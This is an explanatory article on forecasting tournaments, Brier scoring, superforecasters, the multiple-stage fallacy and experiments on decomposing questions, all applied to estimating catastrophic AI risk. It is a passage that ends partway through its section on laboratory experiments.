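# Forecasting tournaments and decomposed questions as ways to estimate catastrophic AI risk

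## Forecasters, scores and the questions they are asked

Since 2022 researchers have used two methods to estimate the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) causes a catastrophe. One is the forecasting tournament, in which many people give probabilities for the same future events and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. The other is decomposition, in which a forecaster splits one large question into smaller ones, answers each, and combines the answers by arithmetic. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has run most of this work, starting with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included specialists in AI and other dangers, as well as generalists with outstanding forecasting records, known as superforecasters. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025)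 reports that the specialists were more pessimistic, above all about AI, and that four months of discussion changed neither group's forecasts much. Which group deserves more trust depends partly on what a forecasting record measures and on how far into the future that record is a guide to accuracy.

### Where superforecasters came from

Most predictions are too vague to check. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, observe that "might happen" can mean a probability of 10% or of 90%, depending on context. Such vagueness can be harmful. In 1961 the American joint chiefs of staff put the odds of a successful invasion of Cuba at roughly 30% and told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance". According to Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Kennedy thought the phrase meant a higher probability.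 A tournament requires every forecaster to give a numerical probability for an event with a written definition and a deadline.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock published the first large study of this kind in 2005. He collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on matters such as whether apartheid would end without violence and whether a coup would remove Gorbachev. The experts struggled to beat simple statistical models, and sometimes even chance. Those who drew on many small explanations (Tetlock's "foxes") did better than those who applied one big theory ("hedgehogs"). The study can't support a general verdict on expertise, though people often cite it as one. The experts had little reason to do their best, because Tetlock had to promise them anonymity and there were no public winners or losers.

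In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the American intelligence community, began a four-year series of forecasting tournaments among five university teams. IARPA chose the questions. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won every year. Its thousands of volunteers forecast more than 500 events, and the project also ran experiments on them. Training in probabilistic reasoning improved accuracy by about 10%, as did working in teams or prediction markets. A better formula for combining the forecasts added a further 35% over plain averaging, according to Tetlock and colleagues.

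Superforecasters were a by-product of this contest. A season lasted about nine months and had more than 100 questions. After each season, the project put the top 2% of its forecasters into elite teams, with five teams of twelve in the second year.

*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* describes superforecasters' high accuracy over hundreds of questions, two years in a row. Luck alone is an unlikely explanation, because someone who finished first among several thousand random guessers would be expected to do about average the next year. About 70% of the first year's superforecasters kept the title in the second, according to Tetlock's later book, as cited in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016). Across all the project's forecasters, the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next was 0.65, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence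 on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*.

Some of this could be due to how the superforecasters were treated. They had unusually good team-mates and a flattering title, and Tetlock and colleagues admitted that they did not know how well the same people would have done without the label. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) provides better evidence because it left out the elite teams. It followed 743 ordinary participants over 199 questions and two years. It compared the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters, chosen after the first 25 questions had closed, when they had attempted only about 15 questions each on average. The two groups stayed more than half a standard deviation apart in accuracy for the rest of the tournament. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) found much the same in a later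 IARPA competition, where past accuracy predicted future accuracy better than intelligence tests and other traits did once enough questions had resolved.

Researchers have found real forecasting skill on the short-term questions where they have measured it. In the two years that Mellers and colleagues studied, questions stayed open for 109 days on average and 418 days at most. A forecast about the year 2100 is far outside that range.

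Forecasting skill is also distinct from knowledge of a subject. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) says that a résumé is enough to identify an expert, while a skilled forecaster is someone who has done well when others scored their forecasts. In the Good Judgment Project, people who knew more about politics forecast better, but the correlation was only about 0.2.

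### Scoring a probability

The standard measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not. Lower is better. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time. (Many papers, including those from the Good Judgment Project, add up the squared errors for "yes" and for "no", which doubles every score on a two-way question and makes 2 the worst possible result.)

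In one XPT question, for example, participants forecast when an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems did so in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and the domain experts 8.6%. The superforecasters' score is (1 − 0.023)², or about 0.95, and the experts' is (1 − 0.086)², or about 0.84. Both are very poor, though the experts' is slightly better. Had the event not happened, the scores would have been 0.0005 and 0.0074, both excellent, with the superforecasters slightly ahead. One question is therefore weak evidence of who forecasts better, so tournaments need dozens or hundreds of them.

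The squaring is there for a reason. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *p* and reports *q*. The score she should expect is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

Her forecast does not affect the second term. The first is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so she does best by reporting what she believes. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper. Many natural-looking rules lack it. If the score were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, rather than its square, anyone who believed an event was less than 50% likely would do best to report zero. A forecaster who believed the probability was 8.6% would then report 0%, and readers would not learn her real estimate.

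The formula also shows that the incentive to report honestly is weak near zero. Someone who believes 8.6% and reports 2.3% worsens their expected score by only 0.004. A forecaster who wants to look sober to colleagues might accept that loss without noticing it.

Accuracy in this sense has two components, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events they give a 10% probability will happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning has perfect calibration but no discrimination. Even calibration is slow to check when probabilities are very small. To learn whether someone's 1% forecasts should have been 0.1%, a scorer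 needs hundreds of them, because in a handful of forecasts almost certainly none of the events will happen at either probability.

Some questions ask for a conditional probability, the chance of one thing if another happens, such as the chance of being late for work if the train is cancelled. In one such question, the Good Judgment Project asked forecasters whether North Korea would carry out another nuclear test if a United Nations committee added names to its sanctions list, and whether it would do so if the committee added none. Only one of these conditions could come true, so only one of the two answers could be checked against what happened.

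### Why the median

Combining a tournament's forecasts into one number usually improves accuracy, because when people err independently their errors tend to cancel. The Forecasting Research Institute found that in the XPT, taking the median (the middle forecast when they are ranked by size) improved on individual accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. But people who have all read the same arguments may share the same errors, which averaging doesn't remove.

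Choosing the median over the mean matters most when probabilities are small. If five people put the chance of a disaster at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 3% and 60%, the mean is about 13%, and nearly all of it comes from the last forecast. The median is 1%, and it would stay at 1% if the last forecast were 99%. A third method, which averages the forecasts as log-odds (the logarithm of the chance for divided by the chance against), gives about 1.8%. The Good Judgment Project's winning formula averaged log-odds. It also gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records, and it had an adjustable exponent that could push the result towards 0 or 1, on the reasoning that a crowd can collectively know more than its average forecast shows.

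The same five people can therefore produce a headline figure of 1% or 13%. The median is a sensible protection against a typing error or one person's extreme answer, but it doesn't show how far a minority disagrees. If 60 people out of 100 say 0.1% and the other 40 say 50%, the median is 0.1%, the same as if all 100 had given that answer.

### What the questions ask about

People speak loosely of "the chance of doom", but the studies use at least three different outcomes. In FRI's work, a catastrophe is the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* doubts that anything in recorded history meets this definition. It estimates that the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of the world's people, but over decades. In the XPT, extinction means that the human population falls below 5,000, so the question can resolve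 "yes" even if some people survive.

Existential catastrophe is the hardest of the three to define. It usually covers extinction and any collapse from which humanity never recovers. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves rejects the simpler definition of extinction alone. One of her objections is that humanity will inevitably go extinct eventually, so the mere fact of extinction cannot be what people fear. Studies differ on which outcomes other than extinction to include, so a permanent dictatorship or a world run by AI systems might count in one study but not in another.

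A risk estimate can depend as much on which outcome is being forecast as on who is forecasting it. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median superforecaster in the XPT gave a 9% chance of catastrophe and a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 from all causes, while the median domain expert gave 20% and 6%. Comparing the superforecasters' figure for catastrophe with the experts' figure for extinction would wrongly suggest that the superforecasters were more worried.

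Dates matter just as much, because a constant yearly risk that adds up to 10% between 2022 and 2100 adds up to only about 1% between 2022 and 2030. In a later Forecasting Research Institute project, people worried about AI and people sceptical of the danger differed by roughly 20 percentage points on the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports a smaller gap, 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics, when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of harms that included major population decline and very low reported well-being. Since both the outcome and the date changed, the comparison can't show how much each contributed to the smaller gap.

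Readers of the XPT results soon compared them with a much higher estimate from Samotsvety, a separate group of forecasters. Samotsvety had forecast a takeover by misaligned AI (AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend), whereas the XPT question was about deaths. A takeover could in principle leave most people alive. In the discussion under *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, one commenter wrote that the two figures were hard to compare directly, but that such a large gap probably reflected a real disagreement of unknown size.

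### What is missing in the case of AI

The reputation of forecasting tournaments comes from questions about events that resembled earlier ones and resolved within months, while the forecasters were still around to be scored. Forecasts of AI catastrophe have none of these advantages.

Human extinction through AI has no precedent. Good Judgment trained forecasters to start with a reference class, a group of similar past cases, and to base their first estimate on how often the outcome occurred in it before considering what was special about the case in hand. Mellers and Tetlock are fairly optimistic about forecasting events that have no such class, since their volunteers forecast many one-off events with surprising accuracy. But those events did have similar past cases. One question was whether Bashar al-Assad would lose power in Syria, and many rulers had lost power before him. For human extinction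 through AI, one forecaster may start from the many new technologies that did not end humanity, and another from what happened to other species when humans arrived. Their starting estimates will differ by orders of magnitude, and past frequencies can't show which comparison is right.

Paying forecasters for accuracy also fails, because nobody would remain to pay or be paid if humanity died out. The Brier score's term for "it happened" drops out because no one ever computes it. That leaves only *q*², the score if humanity survives, which a forecaster minimises by reporting zero whatever they believe, so the rule is no longer proper. Catastrophe in FRI's sense avoids this problem, at least in principle, since up to nine-tenths of humanity could survive to make and receive payments.

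The questions that matter most for policy may take decades to resolve, and those that resolve quickly may have little to do with the danger. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) call this a trade-off between rigour and relevance in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. One of their remedies is reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting the forecasts of another skilled group and so gives feedback within days. The other is a cluster of early warning signs, which are near-term questions with definite answers. They wanted each sign to correlate strongly with the distant outcome and weakly with the other signs, so that each added new information. Choosing these signs, and working out how much a "yes" on one of them should change the long-run forecast, requires breaking the large question into smaller ones.

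## What splitting a question does to errors

### Chains and scenarios

A forecaster can split a probability in two ways. One is a chain: she lists steps that must all happen, estimates each on the supposition that the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies. For an event *X* and three steps,

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*Y*₁) × *P*(*Y*₂ | *Y*₁) × *P*(*Y*₃ | *Y*₁, *Y*₂),

where the vertical bar means "given". As an example, niplav (2024), who writes about forecasting under that name, asks whether someone's wife will get bread from the bakery today. She has to remember (75%), the car has to work (99%), the bakery has to be open (70%) and it has to have bread left (90%). Multiplying gives 47%. The formula is exact only if *X* happens when all the steps happen and never otherwise. If the car breaks down and she walks to the bakery instead, there is still bread on the table, so 47% was too low.

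The other way is a scenario split. The forecaster divides the future into scenarios, exactly one of which will come true, and weights the event's probability in each scenario by the chance of that scenario:

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*S*₁) × *P*(*X* | *S*₁) + *P*(*S*₂) × *P*(*X* | *S*₂) + …

*Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (Molly, 2025) describes an expert whose first guess is that a distant event has a 10% chance of happening. She then picks a related question and estimates the chance of a "yes", as well as the chance of the distant event after a "yes" and after a "no". Combining the three estimates gives 13%. For example, if the chance of a "yes" is 20%, and the distant event has a 45% chance after a "yes" and a 5% chance after a "no", its overall chance is 0.2 × 0.45 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.13.

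Errors affect the two formulas differently. A scenario split produces a weighted average, which always lies between the lowest and highest conditional probabilities, and an error in one of them counts only in proportion to that scenario's weight. If the expert's 45% should have been 60%, her total moves by three percentage points. A chain has no such floor, because its product can't exceed its smallest factor and every extra step below 100% lowers it further. Most of the argument about decomposition is therefore about chains.

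### When a chain beats a direct guess

Errors are easiest to follow through a chain on a logarithmic scale, where multiplying becomes adding. Suppose a forecaster's estimate of each step is typically off by *s* in natural logarithms. An *s* of 0.3 means being wrong by a factor of about 1.35, in either direction. If the errors on *n* steps are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical error of the whole chain is *s*√*n*. If they all go the same way, the error is *ns*.

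With six steps and an *s* of 0.3, independent errors add up to 0.73, so the final probability is typically off by a factor of about 2. Fully correlated errors add up to 1.8, a factor of about 6. If the errors in any two steps have a correlation of 0.5, the factor is about 4.

The forecaster should compare the chain's combined error with the error of guessing the answer directly. Suppose her direct guesses are typically off by a factor of 3. A six-step chain is better only if she can estimate each step to within a factor of about 1.6 when the errors are independent, or about 1.2 when they are fully correlated. If she doubles the number of steps, the error on each must fall by about 30% to keep the combined error the same when errors are independent, and by half when they are fully correlated.

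A chain helps when the steps are much easier to judge than the whole and when the forecaster's mistakes about them have different causes. The bakery's opening hours and the state of the car meet both conditions fairly well, but steps in a long-run forecast about technology often don't. Molly gives the example of a person who uses one idea, such as "institutional competence", to answer several questions that someone else would judge separately. If that person is wrong about institutions, all of those answers will be wrong in the same direction.

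Because a probability can't exceed 100%, a forecaster can overestimate a step whose true probability is 90% by a factor of at most 1.11. If she is off by a factor of 1.35, she must have said 67%. Large errors about likely steps are therefore always underestimates, so her estimate for a chain of such steps will tend to be too low even if she has no bias in either direction.

Splitting a question does the most damage when a forecaster errs in the same direction at every step. If there are six steps, each with a true probability of 0.9 given the ones before, the correct product is 0.9⁶, or 53%. A cautious forecaster who says 0.7 each time gets 0.7⁶, or 12%. Her caution looks harmless on any single step, where it adds only 0.04 to her expected Brier score, but it adds 0.17 on the final answer. Asking more people doesn't help if they are all cautious in the same way.

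### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, named this pattern the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example, in the wiki entry *Multiple stage fallacy*, is a forecast that the statistician Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six, and prediction markets put his chance of the nomination at 75%, whereas a 50% chance at each of the two remaining stages would have given 25%.

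Yudkowsky concedes that a low forecast may have been reasonable in August 2015, since Trump surprised many people. He objects to how Silver estimated the later stages. Silver should have asked how Trump would do in the spring given that he had already won in Iowa, New Hampshire or wherever else the earlier stages required, since a candidate who had done that would be much stronger than Silver took Trump to be. Silver knew the rule about conditional probabilities, but Yudkowsky argues that people who know it still revise their beliefs too little when they imagine a surprise, and revise them further when it actually happens.

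An extreme case shows how large this mistake can be. A box holds six batteries from one batch. The batch is equally likely to be good, in which case all six work, or bad, in which case none do. The chance that all six work is 50%. Someone who gives each battery a 50% chance and multiplies, forgetting to condition on the others, will get 1.6%.

Yudkowsky also objects that most people prefer probabilities in the middle of the range and that they leave out some routes to the outcome. To them, 95% sounds overconfident, especially if they have read the research on overconfidence. But if an event has a true probability of 90% and someone splits it into 24 steps, those steps must average about 99.6%. A forecaster who never goes above 95% will end up at 29% or less, and a sceptic who wants a low number can get one by listing more steps. Silver's list of stages also left out a route. Trump won enough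 delegates in the fifth stage to avoid a convention fight, so the sixth stage was not a hurdle. Yudkowsky called this way of reasoning "a doomed methodology" and concluded that nobody should use it.

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied the criticism to AI in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe by multiplying the probabilities of a series of premises. Soares argued that anyone who tries to look "reasonably uncertain" about each of *n* steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the subject, which is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three. When he tested himself, his quick answers to a three-step version of Carlsmith's argument multiplied to 77%, and his answers to a six-step version multiplied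 to 69%. These are one person's rough guesses, but he had predicted the direction of the change beforehand, and his estimate fell even though he was trying to avoid the fallacy and gave two of the six steps 100%.

Soares also explained why restating an argument in reverse doesn't check it. Saying that humanity survives if any one of six things fails to happen pushes cautious people towards a survival probability of 63 in 64, the same answer as before. He suggested building a separate chain of conditions for survival. Humanity might need at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research culture that takes the problem seriously. If the probabilities are 50%, 75% and 60%, they multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith answered that humanity might not need all three to survive. This is Yudkowsky's own point about omitted routes, and here the omission makes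 survival look too unlikely.

Carlsmith's main reply was that some claims do require many things to happen. The chance that someone wins the lottery and is then struck by lightning while a shark eats them is tiny, and a forecaster should estimate it by multiplying probabilities. The skill lies in finding the steps a claim requires. Where one underlying fact affects several steps, he proposed making that fact a premise. In Trump's case, it might be "Trump is actually a really effective campaigner", with some allowance for his winning even if he isn't.

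This turns the chain into a scenario split with a chain inside each scenario. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the candidate is an effective campaigner, who passes each of six stages with probability 0.9, and a 70% chance that he isn't, in which case he passes each with probability 0.5. His average chance of passing any one stage is 62%, and multiplying six of those gives 6%. The correct answer is 0.3 × 0.9⁶ + 0.7 × 0.5⁶, or 17%. Once he has passed four stages, the chance that he is an effective campaigner has risen from 30% to 82%, and his chance of passing the last two is 71%. The numbers are invented, but they show that a low forecast in August and a forecast like the market's 75% in March can both be sensible.

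Jeff Kaufman, a programmer and blogger, defended chains more broadly. He had written a post estimating the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) would work, which Yudkowsky called an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" instance of the fallacy. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman replied that he had conditioned every step on the ones before it, as a footnote in the post said, and that he had looked for other routes to revival and found none that mattered. He also denied being a motivated sceptic, saying he would have signed up if the result had been high enough. He accepted that it is very hard to imagine having seen the earlier steps happen, and that this is a reason to take such forecasts less seriously. An early version of his model also had so many "other" categories that together they gave a 75% chance of failure.

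Kaufman's best evidence is the conversion funnel, which businesses use to predict what share of the people who see an advertisement will click on it, fill in a form and pay. People estimate each step and multiply, and in his experience this works much better than guessing the overall rate. This shows that multiplying stages isn't a mistake in itself, which also follows from the chain formula, a theorem of probability. But a business has seen thousands of customers reach each step and can count how many went on to the next, so its data already include the conditioning that Silver found so difficult. Nobody can count how many civilisations that built dangerous AI went on to lose control of it, so a forecaster has to imagine the conditions at every step after the first.

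### Listing the ways an event could happen

Chains tend to push estimates down, but spelling out the ways an event could happen pushes them up, an effect psychologists have tested in experiments. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. People judge "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" to be more likely than "death from an accident", though both describe the same thing. Tversky and Koehler called this spelling-out "unpacking". Unpacking the alternatives to an event lowers the event's judged probability.

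In their theory each description has a certain amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of *A* as against *B* is

*s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)).

If *A* has support of 2 and *B* has 8, people judge *A* to be 20% likely. If someone then unpacks *A* into three possibilities that each have support of 1, the total support for *A* becomes 3. Its judged probability rises to 3/11, or 27%, though nobody has learned anything new.

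Doctors also give a group of diagnoses more total probability when more of them are listed separately. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half's list also included appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. The total probability of everything except gastroenteritis and ectopic pregnancy should have been the same in both groups, but it averaged 50% with the short list and 69% with the long one. The average for gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

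The doctors may have forgotten appendicitis until they read the word, but a second experiment used outcomes they could not have forgotten. Redelmeier and colleagues told 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv about a 67-year-old man who had had a heart attack. Each physician estimated the probability of one of four outcomes: dying in hospital, dying within a year of leaving, living between one and ten years, or living longer than that. The average answers were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%. Every group also overestimated its outcome compared with the frequencies in the medical literature.

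To test whether people exaggerate the probability of whatever they are asked about, Redelmeier and colleagues gave the same case to 149 medical students in Toronto. They asked half for the chance that the patient would survive his hospital stay and the other half for the chance that he would die. The average answers were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. Each question named one of the only two possible outcomes, so neither outcome was left vague and undervalued. The support formula predicts this result because the two answers share a denominator and must add up to one. *Medicine in words and numbers*, a later survey with similar cases, reports totals above 100% whether respondents answered in words or in numbers, and higher totals when the list of diagnoses was longer.

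The effect can also influence decisions. In the last experiment, 148 students read about a woman taking steroids who had a fever and headache, and decided whether to recommend a brain scan. When the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible cause, 20% recommended the scan, compared with 32% when it also mentioned four more serious conditions.

A report that describes eight ways in which AI could kill a large part of humanity may raise readers' estimates even if they had already allowed for all eight under "something goes wrong". *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* points out that adding the probabilities of alternatives can make an estimate too high, just as multiplying the probabilities of steps can make it too low. If ten mutually exclusive routes to an event have a 2% chance each and someone gives each 5%, the total is 50% instead of 20%. People seldom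 write out the sum. More often they call the case for a danger "disjunctive", meaning that any of several routes would be enough, and leave listeners to imagine a large total.

But a higher estimate after unpacking can be more accurate, since the original guess may have been too low. fs.blog's *Mental Model* quotes a warning from Tversky and Daniel Kahneman that a complex system can be likely to fail even when each part is very reliable. A machine with 100 essential parts, each with an independent 1% chance of breaking, has a 63% chance of breaking down, and few people would guess that high. The Tel Aviv answers were too high and couldn't all be true, but the Stanford experiment doesn't show whether 50% or 69% was nearer the truth. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend unpacking both sides to the same level of detail. For AI, that would mean listing the ways a disaster could be averted alongside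 the ways it could happen.

Unpacking can also have the opposite effect. According to *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, people judge an outcome less likely when they learn both the routes to it and the probability of each. Across six experiments, a small share of participants who gave very low answers accounted for at least part of this effect, apparently because they didn't realise that the probabilities should be added. Making the information easier to understand reduced the effect. A forecaster who adds the probabilities on paper avoids that mistake, though her estimates for the separate routes may still be too high.

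### Medians do not multiply

Tournaments usually report the group's median answer to each question. Multiplying the medians for the separate steps in a chain can give a result far from what the forecasters in the group believe.

Suppose three forecasters each estimate the two steps of a chain:

| Forecaster | Step 1 | Step 2, given step 1 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
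| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.09 |

The median forecast for the event is 9%, but multiplying the medians for its two steps gives 25%, nearly three times as much. Two of the three forecasters think the event is unlikely, but they disagree about which step will fail. Taking the median of each step separately hides their agreement that the event is unlikely.

The discrepancy can also go the other way. If the three pairs of answers had been (0.5, 0.9), (0.9, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.1), the medians of the steps would still be 0.5 and 0.5, and their product 25%, but the median forecaster's answer would be 45%. A reader who sees only the medians of the steps can't tell which of these groups produced them.

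The remedy is to multiply each forecaster's answers together first, then take the median of the products. This requires everyone to answer every step, which is hard to achieve in a long tournament. Geometric means avoid the difficulty because averaging before or after multiplying gives the same result, about 13% in the table. However, a single answer of zero makes the whole geometric mean zero.

Scenario splits have the same weakness. Three people might each put 80% on a different one of three scenarios and 10% on each of the others. The median weight for every scenario is then 10%, and the medians add up to only 30%. An organiser who used these medians in the scenario formula would leave out 70% of the probability.

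### Conditional forecasts and causes

An accurate conditional forecast can still mislead someone deciding what to do. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, imagines asking in 2025 whether the American economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 elections. The right answer could be yes even if the Democrats do the economy no harm, because a bad economy in 2026 would turn voters against the party in power and might last into 2027.

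A forecast about AI regulation could mislead in the same way. Suppose there is a 20% chance of an alarming AI accident in the next few years. A strict safety law has an 80% chance of passing after an accident and a 10% chance otherwise. Without the law, the risk of catastrophe is 10% if the accident has happened and 1% if it hasn't, and the law halves the risk either way. An accurate forecaster would then give a 3.5% chance of catastrophe if the law passes and 1.5% if it doesn't. The first number is higher because the law passes mostly after an accident, when the risk is already higher. A legislator who took the difference to be the law's effect would vote against a law that halves the risk.

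The scenario formula still gives the correct total risk. Weighting the 3.5% risk with the law by the 24% chance that it passes, and the 1.5% risk without it by the 76% chance that it doesn't, gives about 2%. The formula depends only on how often events occur together. But to decide about the law, the legislator needs to compare a future in which it passes with the same future in which it doesn't, and only one of them will happen.

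Forecasters can get closer by conditioning on the other causes too. If they give separate answers for worlds with and without an accident, the law's benefit becomes visible in both. Alexander notes that ten such yes-or-no variables would make 1,024 combinations, far too many for human forecasters but possibly not for AI systems. A cause that nobody thought of would still distort the comparison. FRI is trying to measure how well AI forecasters handle the difference by having them forecast games of *Freeciv*, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision, and see what would have happened otherwise.

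## Laboratory experiments on decomposition

Whether splitting a question helps depends on how large people's errors are and whether they go in the same direction, which arithmetic alone can't determine. Since the 1970s, researchers have measured these errors by asking some people for an answer directly and others for its parts, then comparing both with the truth. Most of their experiments concern quantities anyone could look up, such as the number of cars a country imports. A few concern probabilities, and fewer still concern events that hadn't yet happened when participants answered.

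### Estimating quantities

In 1975 the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong and two colleagues asked people questions such as how many packs of Polaroid film Americans had used in 1970. They concluded that breaking a question into parts and multiplying the estimates usually improves accuracy and rarely harms it. Armstrong later came to think this conclusion was too favorable to decomposition. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) proposed in *Judgmental Decomposition* that people have little sense of how big very large numbers are, so decomposition should help only when the answer is huge and unfamiliar. For example, a misprint in the 1975 paper gave the number of cards people had sent to a Philadelphia radio station as 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million, and other papers repeated the figure without anyone objecting.

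To test the idea, MacGregor and Armstrong recruited 280 people through a newspaper at the University of Oregon. They assigned them at random to guess directly or to estimate components that the experimenters had chosen. The measure of error was a ratio, so an answer that was twice the truth or half of it scored 2, and a perfect answer scored 1. The averages (geometric means) were:

| Quantity | True answer | Error, direct | Error, decomposed |
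|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, inches | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 |
| American presidents | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 |
| Bank failures in a year | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 |
| Area of the US, square miles | 3,540,940 | 33.88 | 1.70 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16,900,000 | 7.76 | 10.96 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23,400,000 | 19.95 | 15.85 |
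| Car accidents per year | 24,100,000 | 93.33 | 1.86 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124,000,000 | 17.38 | 10.00 |
| World wheat harvest, bushels | 4,243,000,000 | 45.71 | 6.92 |

Decomposition did better on five of the six large quantities and worse on three of the four small ones. The gains for area, accidents and wheat are far too large to put down to chance, but those for shoes and trousers could easily be luck. MacGregor and Armstrong report "approximately a 20-fold improvement" for the large quantities overall, but they got this figure by subtracting one error ratio from the other and taking the median. Dividing the ratios is more natural and gives improvements by factors of 1.7 and 6.6 for the two middle problems.

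The Argentine question shows how decomposing a question can make estimates worse. One component was the population of the United States, a nine-digit number, although the question's answer had only four digits. The typical participant got the population wrong by a factor of about 2. The estimates also became more scattered, with the middle half spanning a factor of nearly 140, compared with 10 for the direct guesses.

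The cutoff for a large number is somewhat arbitrary. MacGregor and Armstrong first defined an extreme number as one with more than seven digits, but changed this to seven or more after reanalysing two older experiments. Under the first definition, the area of the United States, which gave one of their best results, would not have counted as extreme. Still, the older data show a similar pattern. In six problems from a 1988 experiment with large answers and wide disagreement, direct estimates were off by a factor of about 99 and decomposed ones by a factor of 3. In five problems with smaller answers and less disagreement, decomposition raised the error factor from 1.8 to 2.3.

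Decomposition did more to remove extreme errors than to produce accurate answers. Across all ten problems in the 1994 experiment, 10.9% of direct guesses and 9.0% of decomposed ones fell within 10% of the truth. Participants had expected 38.9% and 32.6% to do so, respectively. Those who decomposed were slightly less overconfident, mostly because they were less confident to begin with.

A harder test of decomposition is whether people can say how uncertain they are. In *Divide and conquer?*, Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993) asked people for five fractiles of almanac quantities instead of a single best guess. A fractile is a value that the true answer has a stated chance of falling below, so if a person is well calibrated, the true answer should exceed their 99th fractile on about one question in a hundred. One group gave fractiles for the quantity itself, a second gave them for components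 that the experimenters had specified, and a third chose its own components and how to combine them.

Neither form of decomposition had a significant effect on accuracy, which Henrion and colleagues judged by the medians of the distributions. Calibration didn't improve significantly either. Direct estimates tended to be too low, with the true value often above the 99th fractile, while decomposed estimates tended to be too high, with the true value often below the 1st. Who had chosen the components also made no difference.

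This null result is hard to reconcile with the usual advice to decompose when the parts are easier to judge than the whole. According to MacGregor and Armstrong, Henrion's participants said the components were easier, and the experimenters had even given them the American population. Finding the parts easier was apparently not enough to make decomposition help. The opposite biases suggest making both kinds of estimate and averaging them. MacGregor's 2001 review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, similarly advises forecasters to try several decompositions of the same problem and combine the results into one estimate. People seem inclined to combine estimates anyway. In a 1991 experiment by MacGregor and Sarah Lichtenstein, participants who had two estimates of a quantity from different methods generally settled somewhere between them.

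### Averaging out random error

The clearest success with probabilities comes from splitting a question into scenarios. Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher (1996), in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, ran two experiments in which graduate business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions. In the direct version, students gave a probability for each question. In the conditioned version, they split the question on whether a related event was true, and the experimenters combined the three resulting probabilities with the scenario formula. Students filled in the questionnaire more than once so that the experimenters could see how much their answers changed. The experimenters measured accuracy with a quadratic score, the same type as the Brier score. Conditioned answers were more stable and more accurate than direct ones.

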